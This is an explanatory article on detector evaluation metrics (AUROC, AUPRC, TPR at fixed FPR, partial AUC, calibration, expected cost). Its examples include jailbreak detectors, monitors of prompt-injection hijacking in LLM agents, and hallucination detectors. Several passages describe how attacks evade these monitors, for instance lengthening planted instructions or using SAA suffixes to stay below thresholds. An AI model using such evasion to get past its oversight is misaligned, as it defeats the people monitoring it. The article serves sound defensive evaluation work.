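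Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in research on privacy, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They studied attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. One simple attack guesses "yes" if the model's error on the example is small. Against an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time on a balanced test set, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no training examples. It was good at recognising examples that the model had not trained on, which is of little use to an attacker. An attack that identifies one training example in a thousand with certainty, and guesses at random on the rest, seriously breaches the privacy of the people it identifies, but its AUROC is barely above 0.5.

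### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.75

Suppose detector A scores half the abnormal cases above every normal case and spreads the other half evenly among the normal ones. If every abnormal case is paired with every normal case, the first half score higher in all their pairs and the second half in 50% of theirs, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Detector B spreads all the abnormal cases evenly among the top-scoring half of the normal ones. On average, an abnormal case outscores the entire bottom half of the normal cases and half of the top half. The AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.75.

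| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

At an FPR of 1%, detector A catches the clear half of the abnormal cases and 1% of the rest. Detector B catches only 2%, because its abnormal cases lie among the top half of normal cases, and 1% of all normal cases is 2% of that half. Detector A is better for blocking attacks automatically. Detector B would make a better first screen, since it can clear half of the normal traffic without missing any abnormal cases.

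### Base rates

When abnormal cases are rare, even a detector with a good TPR at a low FPR can produce mostly false alarms. Under the equal-width normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%. If a million requests include 1,000 attacks, it catches 500 of them and flags 1% of the 999,000 normal requests, or 9,990. Its precision is 500/10,490, or 4.8%.

| FPR | TPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
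|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 752 | 49,950 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 222 | 999 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 82 | 100 | 45% |

At an FPR of 1%, precision stays low even with a better detector. It is 7.7% for a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, and would be 9.1% for one that caught all 1,000 attacks. To raise precision further, the operator has to lower the FPR. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about programs that look for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits their performance.

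The general formula is

precision = (prevalence × TPR) / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

It is easier to see what matters if we write it as a ratio:

true alarms / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × (abnormal cases / normal cases)

With one attack per 999 normal requests, the TPR has to be 999 times the FPR before half the alarms are correct.

The same arithmetic applies to rare kinds of hallucination. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models spot fabricated citations in academic papers. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only 4.0% of the citations that GPT-5.1 flags are fabricated, because it is only about twice as likely to flag a given fabricated citation as a given genuine one. On a test set with equal numbers of each, two thirds of its flags would be correct. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the fabricated citations, but if 2% of citations were fabricated, less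 than 3% of their flags would be correct.

The 2% figure is a guess. *HALLMARK* cites a count in which 53 of 4,841 papers at one conference contained at least one fabricated citation. Each paper has dozens of citations, so the share of citations that are fabricated is probably far lower. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to precision because neither requires knowing the prevalence.

### Where deployed detectors operate

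Anthropic's detector for conversations about weapons of mass destruction shows how low a practical FPR can be. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier system had flagged 0.38%, which Anthropic considered a barrier to using it widely. Some of the flagged queries were presumably real attempts to get dangerous information, so the FPR was at most about 0.05%. FPRs this low cover so little of the ROC curve's horizontal axis that a change in the true positive rate there would hardly affect the area.

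The detector has two stages. A probe that needs little compute runs on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that needs more. A false alarm from the probe only adds some computation, so the probe can have a much higher FPR than the system as a whole.

Researchers also need many normal cases to measure such low rates. If a detector flags none of *n* normal cases, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the FPR is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 normal cases with no false alarms, but many test sets in this field have only a few hundred.

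Detectors with a high AUROC can also miss many abnormal cases under looser FPR limits. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests agent monitors that combine hidden states with observable behaviour. On one test set, such a monitor had an AUROC of 0.957. At thresholds chosen to keep the FPR within 5% and 10%, it caught 64% and 74% of abnormal cases, short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance. Thresholds stricter than the limit requires may explain part of a shortfall like this. On unfamiliar requests from a different test set, the threshold for a 5% limit flagged only 2.1% of normal cases, and the monitor caught 71% of abnormal ones.

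### Hijacked agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, worked out what a high AUROC would mean for a security team that reviews an agent's sessions after they end. The detectors search the record of the agent's tool calls for signs that a prompt injection has hijacked the agent. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

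Their main benchmark was AgentDrift, which has 12,536 sessions written by a language model, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They trained several detectors and set each one's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and uses it to check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck needs no training and has its own rule for raising an alarm. The table gives results on new AgentDrift sessions, with precision calculated for a prevalence of 2%.

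| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the agent's behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus counts of each tool used | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

The regression with tool counts has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. But among 1,000 sessions that include 20 attacks, it flags 203, of which about 15 are attacks, giving 12.2 false alarms for each true one. In the test set, where half the sessions are attacks, precision at the same threshold is 80%.

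An FPR of 19% is very high for an alarm. A stricter threshold would improve precision but miss more attacks. The 2% rate of successful hijacks is also an assumption. If the true rate were 0.1%, precision at the 19% FPR threshold would be 0.4%.

The kind of normal session affected precision as much as prevalence did. The regression with tool counts flagged 38.7% of AgentDrift's hard negatives, compared with 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions. At 2% prevalence, the regression's precision was 11.7% if all the normal sessions were ordinary, 7.6% with the test set's mix of 27% hard negatives, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also describes the normal cases.

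A classifier that used only the words in each session appeared to solve the problem, with an AUROC of 0.999 and no false positives among the 825 normal sessions. (With 825 sessions, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.4%, which would put precision at about 77%.) But the language model had written each category of session from a different template. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and only 5% of attacks. Deleting digits made almost no difference, so many other words must have revealed the category too.

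### New tools and new benchmarks

Agents often acquire new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues imitated this by hiding a random share of the tool names in the test sessions. The recurrent network ranked sessions best when every name was visible and worst when every name was hidden, with its AUROC falling from 0.936 to 0.674. The AUROC of the regression with tool counts fell from 0.879 to 0.787. The regression on behaviour alone went from worst to best because it never used the names and so stayed at 0.830. When about half of the tool calls used a hidden name, the regression with tool counts ranked sessions no better than the one without.

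The false alarms were worse than one would expect from these AUROCs. With the threshold unchanged, the recurrent network's FPR rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. This happened because no training session contained an unknown tool, so the network had never learned to handle its special input for unknown tools. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training kept the FPR between 5% and 7%, however many names were hidden in the test.

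A detector's threshold can fail even when its ranking remains accurate. Another detector turned the text of each step into an embedding, so it treated a new tool name like any other text. When Abbasi and colleagues left each of the five domains out of training in turn and tested on it, the detector's AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959. But its FPR, which had been 0.1% on familiar domains, rose to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the new ones. In the other two, its TPR fell to 34.5% and 62.0%. An operator could not have told from the AUROC which of these failures to expect.

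Attackers can also exploit the cues these detectors use. Most of the behavioural signal came from the length of the tools' outputs, and an attacker writes part of those outputs. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted instruction cut the TPR of the regression with tool counts from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the recurrent network's TPR to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent.

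They then tested the detectors on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 there, no better than guessing. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo sessions, so the task was learnable. But the two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful hijack, and it isn't clear which difference caused the failure. AgentDojo also has a giveaway, since five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the normal ones.

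AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, did transfer. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, which may have helped. Despite the nearly identical AUROCs, its alarms were much more reliable with Claude. It flagged 3.8% of normal sessions with Claude and 17.3% with Llama. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 32% with Claude and 9.6% with Llama. The 32% is uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because there were only 392 normal AgentDojo sessions. The Claude version's low false positive rate didn't carry over to AgentDrift, where it flagged 31.3% of normal sessions and its precision was 5.4%.

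### Thresholds set on the wrong traffic

Researchers often set a detector's threshold on a tidy collection of harmless instructions, but real users' prompts are more varied. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much this difference matters for jailbreak detection. They set the thresholds for windowed perplexity and the four internal detectors in their AUROC comparison so that each flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly. They then counted how many harmless prompts each detector flagged in ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

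| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Chance could account for an FPR of up to about 9%, because 200 prompts give only a rough estimate of the threshold. Most of the figures are well above that. For MTK and the probe, this is partly because their reference data also includes Dolly prompts, which makes other Dolly prompts score as especially normal. The results were similar on WildChat, another collection of real conversations. Thresholds set on one of the two real collections carried over better to the other than thresholds set on Dolly did.

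Anthropic's experience also suggests that real conversations are a safer basis for setting thresholds. It set two earlier classifier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and they flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

When Tehabsim and colleagues corrected MTK's threshold on ToxicChat, its average TPR over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Much of MTK's apparent protection had depended on an FPR several times higher than intended.

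### Attacks that score just below the threshold

The average also hides large differences between jailbreaks. The table shows some of MTK's results, with its threshold set to flag 5% of real users' prompts. Zulu attacks translate the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates automatically, DrAttack breaks a request into pieces, and JailJudge is a mixed collection.

| Attack | Model | AUROC | TPR |
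|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama 3 8B | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu | Llama 2 7B | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral 7B | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| SAA | Llama 2 7B | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| DrAttack | Mistral 7B | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| JailJudge | Llama 2 7B | 0.895 | 54.8% |
| SAA | Mistral 7B | 0.981 | 100% |

JailJudge has the lowest AUROC in the table, yet MTK caught more than half of its examples. For SAA on Llama 3, the equal-width normal model predicts a TPR of about 63% at an FPR of 5%, but MTK caught one attack in 500.

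This can happen when an attack's scores are bunched together. SAA prompts all follow one template, so a detector is likely to give them similar scores. If every SAA prompt got the same score and 6% of normal prompts scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.94, but the TPR would be zero at any FPR below 6% and 100% above it. MTK's results on Llama 2 are close to this. Its TPR on SAA prompts jumped from 11.4% to 100% as its FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

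The SAA prompts in MTK's test data are also all based on the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new ones from different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. With only the suffix removed, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix evidently kept the prompts below the threshold.

At a stricter limit on false alarms, a detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average AUROC was far higher than that of windowed perplexity. But with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks on average and MTK caught 12.5%, largely because perplexity caught every SAA prompt and MTK caught none. At this limit, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

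### Changing the reference prompts

Which attacks MTK catches can depend on its reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew these prompts at random and kept the test prompts fixed, the share of SAA prompts that MTK caught on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across draws. But MTK's average AUROC changed relatively little when they varied the reference prompts along with its other random choices.

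They also tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks. After they reset the threshold, MTK caught 100% of SAA prompts on Llama 3, up from 0.2%. When they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts instead, the detection rate stayed at 0.2%, so the improvement came from the new prompts' resemblance to SAA attacks.

On Llama 3, the repair slightly lowered the average TPR on the other eleven families, from 78.5% to 72.7%. It made the detector much worse on Mistral, where the TPR on SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average on the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples of a new attack to a detector like this should therefore test it again on the old attacks.

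### When the whole curve matters

Tehabsim and colleagues still recommend reporting AUROC as a measure of how well the scores separate the classes. A detector's developer often doesn't know who will use it, how many false alarms they will accept or how common attacks will be. Choosing a single FPR would then be arbitrary too, and the ranking of two detectors might change between an FPR of 1% and one of 5%.

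AUROC is also steadier on a small test set. Tehabsim and colleagues measured FPRs on 500 normal prompts, and the detection rate on SAA jumped from 11.4% to 100% as false alarms rose from 27 to 38, a difference of only eleven prompts. AUROC uses all 500 prompts and would barely change if the scores of those eleven did.

*HALLMARK* defends balanced benchmarks with a related argument: if one tool has higher precision than another at one prevalence, it has higher precision at every prevalence. This follows from the ratio formula, provided that each tool's TPR and FPR stay the same as prevalence changes. The argument is a good reason to compare detectors on balanced test sets, but a weaker reason to compare them by ROC AUC. TPR and FPR depend on the threshold, and detectors A and B show that which detector is better can change with the threshold.

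Hallucination detection is the strongest case for using more of the ROC curve, because false answers can be far more common than attacks. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), shows at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of real ChatGPT responses from GPT-4o, 22.0% from o3, 11.6% from the main GPT-5 model and 4.8% from the GPT-5 model that reasons before it answers.

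At such rates, even a mediocre detector can be useful at a high FPR. Under the equal-width normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75, about what the better probes reached in *OpenHalDet*, catches 54% of false answers at an FPR of 20%. If a fifth of all answers are false, about 40% of its alarms are correct. That would be too low for blocking answers but might be fine for choosing which ones to check with a web search.

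False answers have probably become rarer since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer again on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI warns that neither result shows how common errors are in ordinary use. If the share of false answers fell to 2%, the same detector's precision at the same threshold would drop from about 40% to about 5%.

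## Other measures reported with ROC AUC

Papers on detectors usually report one or two other numbers alongside AUROC. Some cover only the thresholds an operator might use, and others account for prevalence, calibration or the severity of mistakes.

### Area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate (TPR), as the threshold moves. Software usually estimates the area under it (AUPRC) by setting the threshold at the score of each abnormal case and averaging the resulting precisions. The nine prompts used earlier to draw the ROC curve rank, from the highest score down, as A N A A N N A N N, where A is abnormal and N is normal. The precisions at the four abnormal prompts are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7. Their average, the AUPRC, is 0.747, close to the AUROC of 0.75.

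Many papers state that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC when abnormal cases are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for instance, warns that the many normal cases may dominate AUROC. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

They also argue that the claim is wrong. AUROC is one minus the average false positive rate (FPR) over the same thresholds, and AUPRC has a similar formula:

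AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

Precision divides by the number of cases flagged, so each false alarm lowers it more at a high threshold, where the detector flags few cases. In the nine-prompt example, swapping the second and third prompts raises AUPRC by 0.083, while swapping the sixth and seventh raises it by 0.024. Both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount.

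The choice between the two areas should therefore depend on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how the detector will be used or when misses are the main concern, and AUPRC when false alarms are much more harmful than misses. By that reasoning, AUPRC may well suit a detector that blocks prompts automatically, because of the harm false alarms do rather than because attacks are rare.

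People also object that AUROC looks misleadingly high when abnormal cases are rare. McDermott and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for choosing between models, as long as the measure rises with the right improvements. That seems right for comparisons, but someone who reads an AUROC of 0.95 may still expect few false alarms.

AUPRC can also favour some groups of users over others. If abnormal cases are more common in one group, more of that group's cases tend to get high scores, where corrections raise AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. They repeatedly tried 15 slight shuffles of the scores and kept the best one. Choosing by AUPRC improved the detector for the 5% group and made it worse for the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved it for both. Each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group presumably had about one positive.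 Results on four real datasets were mixed, but the bias tended to grow with the difference in prevalence. A guard model could have this problem if attacks were much more common in one language than in another.

### Correcting precision for prevalence

Random scores have an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so AUPRC values from test sets with different prevalences aren't comparable. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) scored 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then repeated each negative 99 times. The AUROC stayed at 0.866, while the AUPRC fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The AUPRC of 0.354 is arguably more impressive, since random scores would get about 0.01 on the larger set.

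Random scores can also get a high AUPRC if most cases are positives. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) point out in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* that 90% of the cases in one common image test are anomalies, so random scores get 0.90. In the on-device audit of hallucination detectors, Qwen2.5 answered 195 of 200 trivia questions wrongly, so random scores would get about 0.975.

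Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, correct for this by computing the precision that a detector would have at a fixed reference prevalence. If π is the prevalence in the test set and π₀ is the reference,

corrected precision = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 attacks and 10 of 100 normal prompts. Its precision on the test set is 80/90, or 89%. At a reference prevalence of 1%, k is 99 and the corrected precision is 80/(80 + 99 × 10), or 7.5%. Using the corrected precision at every threshold gives a corrected AUPRC.

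The reference prevalence should be close to the prevalence the operator expects. On four datasets where positives made up less than 1% of cases, Siblini and colleagues found that with a reference of 50%, the corrected AUPRC ranked models more like AUROC than like the original AUPRC. If the expected prevalence is uncertain, *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) suggests plotting the corrected precision against prevalence.

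The correction assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same in use, and it magnifies any error in the measured FPR. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks and flags one of 500 normal prompts. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its corrected precision is 29%. If it had flagged none of the 500, its corrected precision would be 100%.

### TPR at a fixed FPR

When an operator has to limit false alarms, the most direct measure is the TPR at that limit, often an FPR of 1%. This TPR can be very low even when the AUROC is respectable. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, PIGuard had an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of AgentDojo attacks but caught only 2.1% of them at an FPR of 1%.

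An average over many types of attack can hide such failures. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, setting thresholds for 5% false alarms. In 11 of the pairings, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one family of jailbreaks, even though its AUROC on that family was 0.85 or more. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the TPR for each family, along with the FPR on realistic traffic.

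A measured FPR of 1% is imprecise when there are few normal cases. If the true FPR at some threshold is 1%, a sample of 200 normal cases will contain two false alarms on average, but it will contain none about 13% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) discusses how many cases are needed to estimate an FPR to within half its true value with 95% confidence. By the usual approximation, that is about 1,500 normal cases for an FPR of 1% and 15,000 for 0.1%. According to the paper, small samples can also make a ROC curve look too good at low FPRs.

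Repeated cases make the problem worse. The AgentDojo test of PIGuard has 585 harmless cases, made up of 195 tool outputs that each appear three times. A detector can flag only one of the 195 without exceeding a 1% false-alarm rate, because flagging two would produce six false alarms, or 1.03%. The threshold therefore depends on the one or two highest-scoring harmless outputs. The researcher also chose the threshold on the same outputs used for testing, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

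### FPR at 95% TPR

Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection more often fixes the TPR at 95% and reports the FPR. If "positive" means abnormal, this is the share of normal cases that an operator would have to flag to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. Lower is better, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that an uninformative detector gets about 95%. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has an FPR of 25% at that TPR if the normal and abnormal scores follow bell curves of equal width.

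But many OOD papers call the normal class positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the measure as the chance that an OOD input passes as normal when 95% of normal inputs pass. If the abnormal class is positive instead, this is the share of abnormal inputs missed at an FPR of 5%, which is a different point on the ROC curve.

The choice of convention can reverse which of two detectors looks better. Detectors A and B from earlier both have an AUROC of 0.75. Detector A easily catches half the abnormal cases, while detector B can label half the normal cases as normal without missing any abnormal ones. The table shows their "FPR at 95% TPR" under each convention.

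| | Abnormal class is positive | Normal class is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 47.5% |
| Detector B | 47.5% | 90% |

AUROC stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped and the scores reversed, so readers can't tell from it which class a paper treats as positive. AUPRC does change, so OOD papers often report it twice, as "AUPR-in" with normal cases as positives and "AUPR-out" with abnormal ones as positives.

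*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) pointed out that papers disagree on which inputs count as positive when they report the false positive rate (FPR), and papers from 2026 still do. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counts OOD inputs that pass as normal as false positives, while *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* counts normal inputs flagged as OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but measures the FPR when 95% of the normal data is correctly classified. By that definition the FPR would be 5% for every detector, because the other 5% of the normal data is flagged as OOD, so the reported figures are presumably miss rates, meaning the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal.

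Under either convention, the measure describes a single point on the ROC curve and can disagree with AUROC. In *AP-OOD*, a small language model had to distinguish posts on the internet forum 4chan from its usual text. The paper's own detector had a better AUROC than perplexity (0.880 compared with 0.651) but a worse FPR at 95% TPR (88% compared with 73%).

### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is the area under part of the ROC curve, usually from an FPR of zero up to some limit. Dividing the area by the limit gives the average TPR over that range. For a limit of 10%, this average is 52.5% for detector A and 10% for detector B, so partial AUC distinguishes the two detectors where AUROC can't. It suits an operator who will accept only a few false alarms but hasn't chosen an exact rate.

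Papers and software scale partial AUC differently. With the same limit of 10%, detector B's raw area is 0.01 and its average TPR is 0.10. Some software rescales the area so that random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1, which gives detector B 0.53. Readers therefore need both the limit and the scaling to interpret a reported value.

The choice of limit can also change which detector ranks higher. On Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that windowed perplexity caught more attacks than MTK at an FPR of 1%, but at 5% MTK caught 57% and windowed perplexity 25%. A partial AUC up to 1% could therefore rank the two differently from one up to 5%. A strict limit also brings back the small-sample problem, because the area then depends on a handful of normal cases.

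### Measures for declining to answer

A language model can decline a question when a hallucination detector gives its answer a high score. To measure how this affects accuracy, researchers remove the highest-scoring answers first and plot the accuracy of those that remain. The area under this rejection-accuracy curve is called AURAC.

Suppose a model answers five questions. Ranked from the highest detector score to the lowest, its answers are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The accuracy is 60% with every answer kept, 75% after removing the first, 67% after removing the first two, and 100% after removing the first three or four. These five figures average 0.80, which is a simple estimate of the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of answers removed. Random detector scores would give 0.60 on average, the same as the model's accuracy with every answer kept.

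AURAC depends on the model as well as the detector. Hajji and colleagues tested RAUQ, the attention-based method, on Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo. Its AUROC was similar on the two models, at 0.800 and 0.790 respectively, but its AURAC was 0.744 on Mistral 7B and 0.828 on Mistral Nemo, presumably because Mistral Nemo gave better answers to begin with.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) removes most of this dependence. Each rejected answer is now replaced by a correct one, and the quality of the whole set goes on the plot. Then

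PRR = (detector's area − random area) / (perfect detector's area − random area)

Random scores get a PRR of 0 and a perfect detector gets 1. If answers are simply right or wrong, the PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1. In the example with five answers, the AUROC is 5/6 and the PRR is 2/3. Hajji and colleagues graded answers on a continuous scale, but RAUQ's PRR was still within 0.01 of the value from this formula on all six of their models. When a paper reports both numbers, the second may therefore add little evidence.

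The PRR doesn't show how much a detector improves a particular model's accuracy. A moderate PRR can mean a large gain if 40% of the model's answers are wrong, but even a perfect detector can add only two percentage points if 2% are wrong. Both measures also average over rejection rates up to 100%, although few operators would want a model to decline most questions. The accuracy at a realistic rejection rate, such as 10%, is easier to use.

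### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how well a detector's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the average gap between the two across groups of cases, weighted by group size. Suppose one group contains a fifth of all answers. If their average predicted probability of being false is 80%, but only 60% are false, the group adds 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.04 to the ECE.

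Baygin and colleagues generated 5,000 cases with known true probabilities, then made the predictions too cautious or too confident without changing their order, so the ROC AUC stayed at 0.825. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.106 for the cautious predictions, 0.013 for the correct ones and 0.094 for the confident ones. The correct predictions had an ECE above zero because of chance variation within the groups of predictions used to calculate it, and their ECE rose to 0.019 with 20 groups instead of 10.

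A detector can be perfectly calibrated even if it can't separate false answers from true ones. If 20% of answers are false and a detector gives every answer a 20% probability of being false, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a score correctly predicts a 50% probability of abnormality on a balanced test set, the same score should predict about 1% in traffic where only 1% of cases are abnormal, provided the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

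### Expected cost and net benefit

An operator who can put a number on the harm from each kind of mistake can compare thresholds directly. In another simulation by Baygin and colleagues, 10% of cases were positive and a miss counted 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose each threshold on one set of 2,000 cases and tested it on another.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | TPR | FPR | Cost per 1,000 cases |
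|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 78% | 3.7% | 473.5 |
| Default of 0.5 | 82% | 6.0% | 414 |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 13.3% | 279.5 |
| TPR of at least 95% | 95% | 19.3% | 274 |

Choosing the highest F1 led to the threshold with the highest cost. The rule that minimized cost on the first set had the second-lowest cost on the other, close to the lowest, so a threshold chosen on one sample may not be the best on the next. Flagging nothing would have cost 2,000, and flagging everything would have cost 900.

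Net benefit uses the same idea but needs only one number, the probability *p* at which an alarm becomes worthwhile:

net benefit = [true alarms − false alarms × p/(1 − p)] / number of cases

If an operator would review a prompt only when it has at least a 10% chance of being an attack, finding one attack is worth nine wasted reviews. A detector that raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones on 1,000 prompts then has a net benefit of (40 − 95/9)/1,000, or 0.029, which is equivalent to finding 29 attacks per 1,000 prompts with no false alarms. If the operator instead requires at least a 50% chance, the net benefit is (40 − 95)/1,000 = −0.055, and the operator would do better without the detector.

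Both measures require someone to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed detections, and people may disagree about how many blocked users are worth one prevented attack. The results also apply only at the test set's prevalence, unless researchers reweight the cases.

### Matching the measure to the use

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks prompts from how well it decides which to block under a limit on false alarms. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats recall as the main measure when a person checks every flag, because the person can easily dismiss false alarms unless they are very common. It estimates that 100 labelled positives are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points.

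The table below combines these recommendations with those of McDermott and Tehabsim and their colleagues, and is not an agreed standard. If the costs of mistakes are known, expected cost or net benefit is a useful addition to any of the last three rows.

| Use | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods with no particular use in mind | AUROC for each kind of abnormality | TPR at one or two low FPRs |
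| Blocking prompts automatically | TPR at a strict FPR, for each type of attack | FPR on realistic traffic, and the number of normal cases behind it |
| Sending cases to a reviewer | Recall at the number of flags the reviewers can handle | Precision at the expected prevalence |
| Declining to answer | Accuracy of the remaining answers at a realistic rejection rate | The model's accuracy without the detector, and AUROC or PRR |
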